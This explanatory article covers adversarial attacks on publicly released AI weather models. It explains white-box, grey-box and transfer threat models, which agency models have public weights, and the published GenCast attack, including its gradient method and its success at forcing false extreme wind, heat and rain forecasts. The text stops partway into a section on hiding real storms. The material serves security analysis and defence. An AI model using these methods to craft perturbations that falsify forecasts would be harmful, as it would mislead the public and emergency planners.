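# White-box, black-box and transfer attacks on publicly released AI weather models

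## How AI weather models work and what an attacker may know about them

An AI weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns in decades of past weather, whereas older models solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Since 2022, AI models have overtaken the best physics-based forecasts on many standard scores, and weather services now run them every day. Like other neural networks, they can respond strongly to a small, carefully chosen change in their input. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned systems, call such a change an adversarial perturbation. How much harm an attacker can do with one depends a good deal on what they know about the model. Attackers may know nearly everything about many weather models, because the developers have published the checkpoint, the file of trained weights that lets anyone run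 the model and compute how its forecast responds to each input value.

### From observations to a forecast

A global forecast starts with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that many national weather services rely on, receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control it makes around 60 million available to its forecasting system, most of them from about 90 satellite instruments, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). These measurements are scattered in space and time, but a forecast model needs one value of every variable at every grid point for the same moment.

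Data assimilation supplies the starting state for a forecast. ECMWF says it combines a previous forecast with newly arrived observations every 12 hours to get a new best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call the analysis. The earlier forecast fills in the places where there are no measurements, and the observations correct it elsewhere.

A physics-based model then carries the analysis forward by solving equations on a supercomputer. The AI models usually replace only this last stage. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS* that data-driven models still take their real-time starting state from a conventional analysis. When ECMWF prepared a substantial update of its analysis, the first version of its own AI model lost skill on the new input, with errors in temperature two metres above the ground rising by up to 20%. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report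 in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that further training on the new analyses removed most of the problem. Although no attack was involved, the episode shows that these networks depend on fine statistical features of their input. A prototype called AI-DOP is an exception because it forecasts directly from observations, with no analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes it running in real time.

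The gridded state is very large. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, uses a grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. That makes 1,038,240 points with 227 variables at each, and so about 236 million numbers for one moment of weather. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, feed the network two such states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and it predicts the state six hours ahead. In symbols, with X(t) for the state at step t and θ for the trained weights:

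X(t+1) = f(X(t), X(t−1); θ)

To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the newest input and repeats the step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which GraphCast completes in under a minute on a single specialised chip. Anything an attacker adds to the first two states therefore passes through the same network 40 times.

### ERA5 and five models

Nearly all the training that produces the weights uses one dataset, ERA5. It is ECMWF's reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one fixed version of the assimilation system over old observations. It gives hourly states from 1940 onwards, and anyone can download it. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) calls ERA5 a key training dataset for AI weather models around the world. The first data from its successor, ERA6, should appear towards the end of 2027. In the simplest form of training, the developers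 give the network a past state, compare its prediction with the ERA5 state six hours later, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.

Five models recur in the research on attacks. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points of a mesh. Its 36.7 million weights were trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines that noise into a weather state, so repeated runs give a range of 15-day forecasts (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023). Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it needs fewer steps to reach a given day (Bi, Xie and colleagues, *Pangu-Weather*, 2022). FourCastNet, an earlier model from NVIDIA and its partners, works on the same 0.25-degree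 grid as Pangu-Weather and takes 28 six-hour steps to forecast a week. ECMWF trained its own model, AIFS, on ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses. AIFS entered full operational service on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025), and ECMWF switched to a second version on 12 May 2026.

### An adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem

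The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It defines an adversarial example as an input modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. Most of the work it surveys concerns classifiers, where success is easy to define as a wrong label. A weather model outputs a long series of maps instead, so the attacker has to specify in numbers which forecast would count as success.

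Write x for the two analysed states that start the forecast, F for the whole chain of steps, z for the forecast the attacker wants, and L for a measure of the distance between two forecasts. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimise L(F(x + δ; θ), z) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how large the change to the input may be.

An attacker can target part of a forecast without specifying a complete map. To produce a false storm over London, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, take the lowest wind speed among all grid points between 51 and 52 degrees north and within one degree of the Greenwich meridian, and minimise its negative. This pushes up the wind speed across the entire box and leaves the forecast for the rest of the globe unconstrained.

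The budget ε is one number that has to cover variables measured in kelvins, pascals and metres per second. Attackers usually divide each variable by its standard deviation first, as the models do internally, so that a budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. The meaning of ε also depends on how the size of the perturbation δ is measured. The maximum norm caps every value separately, while the Euclidean norm caps the total and lets the attacker concentrate the perturbation in one region. Imgrund and colleagues instead require the perturbation of each variable to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most ε. Two attacks with ε = 0.1 may therefore allow quite different perturbations.

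The common way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from some δ₀, often zero, and repeats one step many times. Under the maximum norm the step is:

gₖ = ∇L(F(x + δₖ; θ), z), the gradient with respect to δ

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ − α · sign(gₖ))

The gradient gₖ holds one number for each input value, and its sign indicates whether raising that value slightly would move the forecast closer to the target or further from it. The attacker changes every value by a small amount α in the direction that moves the forecast closer. The projection Π then enforces the budget by setting any entry of δ outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest endpoint.

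A model can respond little to ordinary measurement noise but sharply to a computed perturbation of the same size, because the computed perturbation moves every input value in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss. If each value moves by ε in that direction, the loss falls, to a first approximation, by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. Random noise of the same size moves some values the right way and others the wrong way, so the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is only ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of those entries. For N input values, the first change can be up to √N times the second. GraphCast's two input states hold about 471 million values, so the maximum factor is roughly 21,700. Actual gradients concentrate in certain places and variables, so the true factor will be lower, perhaps much lower.

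Small differences in the atmosphere's starting state grow quickly, which is why forecasters run ensembles, and a good model should reproduce that growth. Some of a model's sensitivity to its input is therefore realistic, and a large change in the forecast after a small change in the input does not by itself prove that the network has a defect.

The weights come in through the gradient. F is a chain of n steps, and by the chain rule its gradient is a product:

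g = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₙᵀ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final forecast, and each J is the Jacobian of one step, a table of how strongly each output value of that step responds to each input value. The entries depend on θ, so someone without the weights cannot compute them. For someone with the weights, standard neural network software computes the product automatically, working backwards from the forecast to the input. Developers use the same method in training to adjust the weights. Lang and colleagues, for instance, computed gradients back through all 12 steps of a 72-hour forecast. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input data. The gradient is harder to compute for GenCast, because each of its steps contains many rounds of refinement, and Imgrund and colleagues had to approximate it.

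An attacker who can run the model but has no access to its internals could in principle estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the forecast changes. For GraphCast, a single gradient would require about 471 million forecasts, which would take one chip about 900 years at a minute per forecast. Other methods need far fewer forecasts but give less precise estimates.

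### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. The NIST taxonomy separates the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and discussions of weather models easily go wrong when they treat these as one.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on a system's availability, on its integrity and on the privacy of its data. Making a weather model forecast a false storm or miss a real one violates its integrity. This is an evasion attack, because the attacker alters the model's input after training. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written for an EU programme, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) mention commodity trading, energy markets and the wish to sway public opinion as possible motives. They add that nobody has observed such attacks on operational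 systems and that an attacker would need substantial expertise and sustained effort.

Capability means what the attacker can alter. The relevant capability in NIST's list is "testing data control", the power to perturb the inputs of a deployed model. For a forecast, this could mean changing the analysis itself or changing some of the observations that go into it. Changing observations is a weaker power because they affect the model's input only through data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker can make slight changes to the gridded state.

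A published checkpoint affects only what an attacker knows. Someone who downloads AIFS can compute a damaging perturbation at home, but the download provides no means of putting it into ECMWF's analysis. It also doesn't reveal the analysis for a forecast that ECMWF has yet to start, and the gradient depends on the starting state x as well as the weights θ. An attacker who must act early has to guess x or find a perturbation that works for many starting states. Vassilev and colleagues describe such "universal" perturbations for image classifiers.

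The taxonomy divides attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box by what the attacker knows. Its general definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of the training data, but its definition of white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters, which are enough for the gradient step. Imgrund and colleagues use "white-box" in this second sense. A grey-box attacker has only some of this knowledge, such as the architecture and training data but not the final weights. A black-box attacker sees at most inputs and outputs. The table divides black-box attacks by what the attacker works with.

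| Access | What the attacker holds | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's architecture and weights | Run gradient steps on the target itself |
| Grey-box | Part of this, for example the architecture and training data | Train a close copy, then run gradient steps on the copy |
| Query-only | The ability to submit chosen inputs to the target and see the forecasts | Estimate the gradient from many forecasts, or search without one |
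| Transfer | Another model in full, the surrogate, and possibly no access to the target | Compute δ on the surrogate, apply it to the target and hope that it still works |

The rows overlap somewhat. Transfer is more a method than a level of knowledge, and a grey-box attacker who trains a copy of the model also uses it, because the copy's weights will not exactly match the target's. Training such a copy is expensive but within reach of a well-funded group. GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's chips, and AIFS took about a week on 64 graphics processors. Query access is less common in weather forecasting than in the cloud services NIST has in mind, which accept a customer's input and return a prediction. A weather centre that publishes its forecasts lets everyone see the outputs, but it does not run its model on atmospheric data supplied by outsiders.

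Transfer attacks take comparatively little effort because the attacker can download a surrogate model instead of training one, but the perturbation may not work on the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that classifiers trained for the same task often learn overlapping decision boundaries, which helps attacks transfer between them. AI weather models share ERA5 as training data, and Lang and colleagues found that the forecast performance of AIFS was much closer to GraphCast's than to that of ECMWF's physics-based model, which they attributed to the shared data and similar training. These findings give a weak reason to expect attacks to transfer between AI weather models, since two networks can perform similarly on ordinary days and still have quite different gradients.

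## Which forecasting models are public, and how close they are to the ones in use

An attacker needs a surrogate only if the weights a forecasting agency runs cannot be downloaded. The developers of nearly all the well-known AI weather models have published a checkpoint, but this does not open every AI forecast to a white-box attack, because agencies rarely run a research model unchanged. They usually fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own analyses, and they replace the weights every few months.

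### What the developers have released

Google keeps GraphCast, GenCast and a newer ensemble model, WeatherNext 2, in one public repository with code, trained weights and demonstration notebooks. In the introduction to an earlier version, Google DeepMind also provides example training code and directs readers to ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. Someone with enough computing power could therefore retrain GraphCast or GenCast as well as run it.

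The name GraphCast covers more than one network. The version in the original research has 37 pressure levels, the heights at which the model represents the atmosphere. It was trained only on ERA5, according to shermansiu in *DeepMind GraphCast*, a copy of the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A second version, meant for real-time use, has 13 levels. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), a comparison of three published models, reports that this version was trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2021. A perturbation made for the first version does not fit the second, because 24 of the 37 levels are missing from the second version's input.

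Other people also build on these releases. *GenCast Distillation* is a network that imitates the one-degree version of GenCast in a single step. GenCast itself needs many rounds of refinement, which make its gradient hard to compute, so an attacker can use the distilled network as a ready-made surrogate.

Huawei's *198808xc/Pangu-Weather* (2023) contains trained models, basic inference code and pseudocode. An attacker can therefore get the weights, but would have to turn the pseudocode into a working program before retraining the model. FourCastNet has two public generations with different architectures. NVIDIA's code for the first is on GitHub, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains in *NCEP Implementation of FourCastNet model using GDAS data as ICs* how to download weights for a small version of the second from an ECMWF server.

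Licences have loosened. The copies of GraphCast and GenCast on Hugging Face carry a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, but Google's current documentation puts the repository's code under the Apache 2.0 licence and everything else under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. In 2024 Microsoft barred commercial use of the weights of Aurora, its model of the atmosphere and other parts of the Earth system, but it now offers Aurora under the permissive MIT licence. *Aurora 1.5*, the July 2026 version, also comes with public checkpoints. These terms would not stop an attacker and matter more to companies that want to test a model for weaknesses legally.

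### What the agencies run

ECMWF's AIFS comes closest to the textbook white-box case. ECMWF runs it in two forms, AIFS Single, which produces one forecast, and AIFS ENS, which produces an ensemble of 51. The second version of both is on Hugging Face, where ECMWF published it. *AIFS ENS v2*, ECMWF's model card for the ensemble, describes the public model as the one that ECMWF runs four times a day. The file is 2.55 gigabytes, and its licence allows any use with attribution. An accompanying notebook downloads recent starting conditions from ECMWF's open data, loads the weights and makes a forecast.

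ECMWF prepares the operational input by interpolating a finer analysis, with a spacing of about 0.1 degrees, onto the model's grid. An outsider who starts from the coarser open data may end up with slightly different input. Some of the data used to fine-tune AIFS, from a prototype of ECMWF's updated analysis, isn't public. That would hinder someone who wanted to retrain the model, but an attacker who already has the finished weights doesn't need the data.

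The match also holds only for the current version. Version 1.1.0 replaced the first operational version of AIFS Single on 27 August 2025 to correct a problem with precipitation, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* records. ECMWF switched to version 2 in May 2026 and, at the same time, stopped producing charts from Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which it had run as experiments. Research on attacks against those four models therefore no longer applies to any forecast on ECMWF's chart pages.

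NOAA runs descendants of GraphCast, and it launched them in December 2025 (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). AIGFS produces a single forecast, and AIGEFS produces an ensemble of 31 forecasts. HGEFS combines those 31 with 31 forecasts from NOAA's physics-based ensemble, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

NOAA's AIGFS has moved away from GraphCast in stages. Its experimental forerunner at first ran Google DeepMind's weights unchanged on NOAA's analyses. For the forerunner's second version, NOAA fine-tuned the weights on data from March 2021 to September 2022, with its own analyses as input and ERA5 as the training target. *NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System* (Registry of Open Data on AWS) reports a significant gain in accuracy and lists the new weights under the originals' non-commercial licence. AIGFS 1.0 had a broader mix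 of training targets, including ECMWF's and NOAA's operational analyses, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. Version 1.1 replaced version 1.0 on 27 July 2026. *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (Michaud, 2026) says that NOAA fine-tuned the new version on four years of its analyses and trained it on forecasts running out to 72 hours.

In December 2025 NOAA offered download links to weights for the demonstration versions of AIGFS and AIGEFS. Weights from that date cannot be those of AIGFS 1.1. The public weights for the ensemble, AIGEFS, may be closer to those in use. NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* explains that NOAA made the ensemble by fine-tuning GraphCast and saving 31 checkpoints along the way, one for each member. NOAA's *Global EAGLE ensemble* gives one command that downloads all 31 without an account. The files match the operational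 ones in number and origin, but the instructions don't state that they are identical.

NOAA may not keep using models derived from GraphCast for long. It has moved its newer demonstration models to Anemoi, the open software framework behind AIFS. NOAA pre-trains these models on more than 40 years of ERA5 data, then fine-tunes them on its own analyses. If one of them replaces AIGFS, GraphCast will be a separate model with similar training data, and an attacker who uses it to develop attacks on the new model will be attempting an ordinary transfer attack.

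The US National Hurricane Center used forecasts from Google DeepMind's cyclone model during the 2025 season, including for the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it hit Jamaica. Google DeepMind released the model's code and weights on 6 August 2026 (*WeatherNext*, 2026). The release contains several checkpoints, each trained on data up to a different date. According to kashif's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a conversion of the model for other software, the checkpoint trained on data through 2024 is the one that ran live that season. The release date therefore matters most for the center, because the public checkpoint is the operational one but appeared eight months after the season ended.

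For 2026, Google DeepMind raised the number of forecasts per cyclone from 50 to 1,000. Its announcement doesn't specify which checkpoint produces them. It could be the 2025 model, the later WeatherNext 2 or a still-unpublished model.

### Where the white-box assumption holds

| Forecast in service | Public weights | Attacker's position |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single and AIFS ENS, version 2 | The operational version | White-box |
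| AIGEFS | 31 fine-tuned members, with no confirmation that they match the operational files | White-box or close grey-box |
| AIGFS 1.1 | GraphCast, and NOAA's fine-tuned weights from before the July 2026 update | Grey-box |
| Google DeepMind's cyclone model, 2025 season | None until August 2026 | Grey-box during the season |
| Google DeepMind's cyclone model, 2026 season | The 2025 model and WeatherNext 2 | White-box if either is in use, otherwise grey-box |

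The 2025 cyclone model counts as grey-box because Google DeepMind had published a preprint on that type of network the same year. Many private forecasting companies publish neither the weights nor the design of their models. The white-box assumption does not hold for those models, so an attacker has to rely on queries or a transfer attack.

How much a grey-box attacker loses depends on how far the two sets of weights disagree about the gradient. Suppose the attacker computes a gradient g from the public weights and moves every input value by ε against its sign, so that δ = −ε · sign(g). Write h for the gradient of the operational model, which the attacker can't see. To a first approximation, the operational model's loss falls by:

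ε · Σ hᵢ sign(gᵢ) = ε (2p − 1) ‖h‖₁

Here p is the share of ‖h‖₁ that lies in input values where g and h have the same sign. A true white-box attacker has p = 1 and gets the full effect. An attacker with p = 0.9 gets 80% of it, and one with p = 0.5 gets none. The formula covers only one small step, and experiments are needed to show whether a perturbation made on one model still works on another in practice.

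Fine-tuned relatives may stay fairly close, because fine-tuning is usually a small part of training. For AIFS ENS version 2, it took 7,900 steps, after 300,000 steps of pre-training. But the number of steps is a poor guide to how much the gradient changes. The trouble AIFS had with ECMWF's updated analyses suggests that even a short round of further training can alter how a network responds to fine detail in its input.

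NOAA publishes its analyses and outlines its fine-tuning, so a capable grey-box attacker could fine-tune GraphCast in much the same way to get a model closer to the operational one. The attacker could also compute a single perturbation that works on all 31 published ensemble members, hoping it will work on the operational model too. Updates make these attacks harder, because ECMWF and NOAA have replaced the weights of their single-forecast models roughly every six to nine months, and a perturbation prepared for one version may fail on the next.

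Ensembles bring in a kind of ignorance that published weights do not remove. In Google DeepMind's cyclone model, each forecast draws 32 random numbers at every step, and these adjust the network's internal layers. The attacker knows the weights θ but not the draws, written w, and so has to minimise the average loss over many of them:

minimise E_w[L(F(x + δ; θ, w), z)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

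This is still a white-box attack, but it takes more computation because each gradient step needs several forecasts. The operational product also combines four separately trained networks. According to kashif, a single full-resolution forecast needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, not counting what is needed to compute gradients.

HGEFS poses a different difficulty because half its members come from a physics-based model, which has no trained weights to download. Mahendran and colleagues argue that the cost and time of crafting an adversarial perturbation for a physics-based system make it unfeasible. That claim is probably too strong. Weather centres have long used adjoint models, programs that work backwards through a physics-based forecast to find how sensitive it is to the starting state, and the same white paper calls them a mainstay of the field. An adjoint model does, however, take far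 more effort to write and maintain than computing a neural network's gradient, which standard software does with almost no extra work.

### Climate emulators

Climate emulators, such as ACE2 from the Allen Institute for AI, are AI models that researchers run for simulated years or decades to study averages and trends. Google's NeuralGCM can produce both weather forecasts and long simulations. It combines a conventional solver for large-scale air flow with a neural network for the remaining processes. Both models' developers trained them on ERA5 and have published the code and weights.

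An emulator usually has no separate operational version. The model in use is the file that a researcher downloaded, and a careful study names the version. Unless the researcher has fine-tuned it, the white-box assumption holds exactly for as long as people rely on the results. Attackers also have motives, since Mahendran and colleagues note that climate predictions influence insurance costs and property prices, for instance through flood risk.

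However, the gradient with respect to the starting state is much less useful here. At six hours a step, one simulated year takes 1,460 steps. If a small difference grew by only 1% per step, the calculated gradient would be about two million times larger after a year. An actual difference stops growing within weeks, once the two simulations differ as much as two unrelated days of weather, and their long-term averages may still be almost the same. The attacker therefore can't use the gradient to work out how to shift those averages.

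An attacker who wanted to distort a climate result would do better to change something that acts throughout the simulation, such as the sea surface temperatures that an ACE2 user supplies or the checkpoint file. Researchers also have more time than forecasters, so they can repeat a simulation from several starting states. This would expose a result that depended on one doctored starting state, but not a doctored sea surface temperature record used in every run.

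### Why developers publish, and what it costs

Openness is almost part of a public weather service's job. ECMWF builds AIFS from open-source components so that its users can run the model themselves. When the ensemble version entered service, Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's Director of Forecasts and Services, said, "Making such a system operational means that it is openly available". Google DeepMind hopes that weather agencies, researchers and nonprofits will adapt its models to local needs. NOAA built its systems from weights that another organisation had given away, which shows that this kind of adaptation can work.

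Mahendran and colleagues discuss the security risk in a white paper they wrote for Eviden, a contractor. ECMWF published the paper in February 2026. Two of its staff were among the reviewers, but the views are the authors' own, and ECMWF accepts no liability for them.

Some researchers consider white-box access a generally realistic assumption for weather models because most of the leading ones are openly available, and Imgrund and colleagues justify their attack on GenCast in the same way. Among operational systems, the assumption is realistic only for AIFS and possibly for AIGEFS, while AIGFS 1.1 gives an attacker slightly less than white-box access. During the 2025 hurricane season, the assumption was wrong for one of the most consequential AI forecasts in the United States.

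Mahendran and colleagues also consider model stealing, the reconstruction of a private model from its outputs, largely irrelevant to ECMWF because ECMWF regularly publishes its models. They make an exception for companies that build closed products on ECMWF's forecasts. Such a company may have a model worth stealing, and an attacker who wanted to manipulate its product would start with less knowledge.

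The authors accept that published details of a model's architecture, data and weaknesses can help attackers. Explanations of a model's behaviour can help them too, for example by revealing how close a forecast is to the threshold for an extreme event. Publishing these explanations adds little risk if the model's weights are public, because an attacker can run the same explanation methods. The authors don't conclude that developers should stop publishing. They consider openness "not inherently problematic", since in most cases an attack would still require a security breach, and they see protecting the data that enter the forecast as the most promising defence.

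That argument is sound, because a checkpoint gives no access to the analysis, but it makes the defence depend entirely on the data. Withdrawing the weights now would not take back copies already downloaded. The other reassurance, that nobody has seen such an attack in operation, is less convincing. When the paper appeared, AIFS Single had been operational for less than a year and NOAA's systems for about two months. An attacker would also try to keep the perturbation within the range of ordinary measurement noise, so a forecaster might well mistake the result for an ordinary bad forecast.

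## The attack on GenCast with full access to its weights

Using GenCast's public weights, Imgrund and colleagues computed slight changes to the model's input that made it forecast extreme wind, heat and rain over cities where no such weather was coming. They released a preprint in April 2025 and presented the final version that October at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where all three authors work. They describe the attack as the first on AI-based weather forecasting and have published the code.

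### The assumed attacker

The attacker in this study wants to change the forecast for a chosen region, not to make GenCast less accurate in general. The study assumes the attacker controls the data from one polar-orbiting weather satellite. Such a satellite covers the whole Earth in about 12 hours, so its data can influence the analysis almost everywhere. The study points out that a government could falsify the data from a satellite it operates.

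White-box access is plausible because the leading models are open, which the study attributes to a lack of serious security concerns so far. The study estimates that without the weights, even 1,000 queries to an operational forecast would take 500 days. The white-box assumption holds for GenCast, whose weights are public. But none of the agency forecasts described in the previous section comes from GenCast, so the study shows what an attacker could do to a model of this type, not to a forecast that the public was receiving.

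Even with the weights, the attacker has to compute the perturbation before GenCast's two starting analyses exist. Imgrund and colleagues did not address this problem in the preprint. In the final version, they suggest running GenCast from the two preceding analyses and using its predictions instead. This is sensible, but their algorithm takes the actual analyses as input, and they report no separate test with predicted ones. An attacker working in real time might therefore do somewhat worse than they report.

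### Getting a gradient out of GenCast

In each of GenCast's 12-hour steps, the network d starts from a field of random noise, Z₀, and removes some of it on every pass:

Zᵢ₊₁ = d(X(t−1), X(t), Zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁)

On each denoising pass, the network receives the two most recent weather states, the current noisy estimate, and the noise levels before and after the pass. Imgrund and colleagues count 40 passes per forecast step, so a two-day forecast, which has four steps, needs 160 passes in a row. Computing an exact gradient would mean working back through all 160, which Imgrund and colleagues call computationally prohibitive. GenCast's developers faced the same problem and avoided it by training the network on one denoising pass at a time.

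The random start causes trouble of its own, because a perturbation tuned to one draw of the noise may do little under the next.

Earlier attacks on diffusion models used a shortcut from training, in which one noise level is picked at random and the finished output is computed from it in a single pass. The gradient then takes little compute, but its usefulness depends on the noise level, because the perturbation can alter the forecast only slightly at low levels and a great deal at high ones. The gradient therefore varies widely between iterations, and the optimisation progresses unsteadily.

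Imgrund and colleagues instead run a much shorter version of the whole process. They divide the noise levels, from high to low, into n consecutive groups and draw one level from each. The shortened process starts with noise at the highest drawn level, denoises it through the others in turn, and finishes with a pass down to zero. They use n = 2, so a 12-hour step takes two passes instead of 40, and the two-day forecast takes eight instead of 160. They make fresh random draws in every iteration, so over 50 iterations the perturbation has to work for many of them. An attack on any random ensemble must minimise the average loss over the noise, and this method in effect does so with little compute.

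The GenCast attack takes little computation by the standards of the field. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) ran it for comparison in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, a search for small changes to the atmosphere that might reduce heavy rain. The attack took 14.1 seconds per event when the target was 12 hours ahead. The two-day attack needs four times as many passes, so it might take about a minute on similar hardware.

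### Holding the perturbation within its budget

After each iteration a projection brings the perturbation back within the budget. Write δ_v for the part of the perturbation that affects variable v, and μ_v and s_v for its mean and standard deviation across all grid points. The projection is:

Π_ε(δ_v) = (δ_v − μ_v) · min(ε, s_v) / s_v

Subtracting the mean prevents the attacker from making the whole planet slightly warmer, which someone with only a small share of the observations could hardly do. The fraction leaves the perturbation unchanged if its standard deviation is at most ε and shrinks it otherwise. If the standard deviation is 3ε, for example, every value is divided by three.

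The rest of the algorithm is standard. It averages the gradients from recent iterations, a technique called momentum, and reduces the step size along a cosine curve from 2ε to almost zero.

This budget limits the spread of each variable over the globe but puts no separate cap on any one grid point. The grid has N = 65,160 points. An attacker who spent the whole allowance for one variable on k of them could change each by about:

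ε √(N / k)

For 100 points, that is about 26ε. The paper gives no figures for how concentrated its perturbations are, although this affects how easily a weather centre could notice them.

### What a budget of 0.25% means

The choice of ε is based on a rough estimate of one satellite's share of the observation error. About 100 satellites supply ECMWF's data assimilation, so the paper attributes roughly 1% of the total observation error to an average satellite. Observation error is usually larger than background error, the error in the short forecast that assimilation combines with the observations. The paper therefore uses background error as a conservative reference and lets the attacker increase the noise by at most 0.25%. To estimate the background error, it subtracts ERA5 states from single 12-hour GenCast forecasts and averages the variance of the differences for each variable.

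The paper describes the limit as 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Taken literally, this would make ε equal to 0.0025σ_b, where σ_b is that standard deviation. The authors' own formula for the noise implies a much larger perturbation. When two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total noise is:

√(σ_b² + ε²)

If ε is 7% of the background error's standard deviation σ_b, the total noise is √1.0049 σ_b, or about 1.0025σ_b, an increase of only 0.25%. In general, allowing a small relative increase r in the total allows a perturbation of about σ_b√(2r). If 12-hour temperature forecasts had a typical error of 1°C, the full budget would allow typical changes of about 0.07°C, not 0.0025°C.

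Three pieces of evidence point to the larger figure. Imgrund and colleagues plot their results against the "increase in noise". Their conference slides show the attacker's contribution as a small variance added to the natural variance. Ueyama and colleagues, "following the original implementation", set ε to 0.07 in normalised units, which is the same 7% if the unit is the background error.

Neither figure is a share of the measurements, but the paper's abstract describes the attack as changing "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", and BIFOLD repeats this in its announcement. Mahendran and colleagues also understood the attack to need access to very few measurements. In the experiments, however, the projection does not limit how many values the attacker may change, so the perturbation can slightly alter all of the more than five million values in a single state. The 0.1% seems to come from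 the increase in noise that was enough to produce an extreme forecast.

The estimate of σ_b is also a global average, so the budget is the same over a poorly observed ocean as over Europe, where the analysis is more accurate and a perturbation of the same size is harder to hide.

### False extremes over 100 cities

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each city, they picked a random time in 2022 and tried to increase the wind speed, temperature or 12-hour rainfall there by perturbing the input two days earlier. They used the one-degree version of GenCast, with 50 optimisation steps per attack and perturbation budgets from 0.02% to 0.25%. They ran GenCast five times to judge each attack and took the median change, so that one favourable noise sample could not make an attack count as a success.

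They also defined extreme weather, using a single threshold for each variable. For every location and year, they found the largest departure from the normal value for the date. They then took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima at each location and averaged it over the globe. Ueyama and colleagues used the same method for rain and got a threshold of 0.06668, presumably in metres, which would be about 67 millimetres above normal in 12 hours. They found only 219 such events worldwide in 2022.

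| | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain over 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | About 0.08% | About 0.08% | Under 0.05% |
| The same as a perturbation relative to σ_b | About 4% | About 4% | Under 3.2% |
| Average change in the forecast at 0.25%, or about 7% of σ_b | +30.7 m/s | +24.6°C | +221 mm |

An extra 30.7 metres per second is 111 kilometres an hour, enough to raise even a light breeze to hurricane strength, which begins at 119 kilometres an hour. The extra rain is more than three times the threshold that Ueyama and colleagues calculated.

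Cities further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but all stayed within the budget on average. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid points lie closer together towards the poles. The single global threshold may also matter, at least for rain, because 67 millimetres in half a day is far more unusual in Leipzig than in Ho Chi Minh City.

The paper compares its attack with adapted versions of two existing attacks on diffusion models. AdvDM was developed to stop image generators from imitating painters' styles, and DP-Attacker disrupts models that control robots. Both rely on a single noise level. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the budget, and only DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures. The gap between these attacks and the new one widened as the budget grew.

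The attack was repeated with parts removed on 200 of the original 1,500 combinations of target and budget to find out which improvements mattered. The figures show how much of the full attack's effect remained.

| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum and the shrinking step size | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| With one noise level instead of two | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
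| Without either improvement | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

The shortened denoising process contributes most to the attack's effect. A developer who tested GenCast with only the simplest version of the attack would have found less than a fifth of the full effect on rain. A weak result from an attack designed for other models is therefore poor evidence that a weather model is robust.

### Hiding a cyclone, a heat wave and a hurricane

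A missed disaster can do more harm than a false alarm. To try to hide three real events, the attack perturbed the input two and a half days before each one peaked, using the full 0.25% budget.

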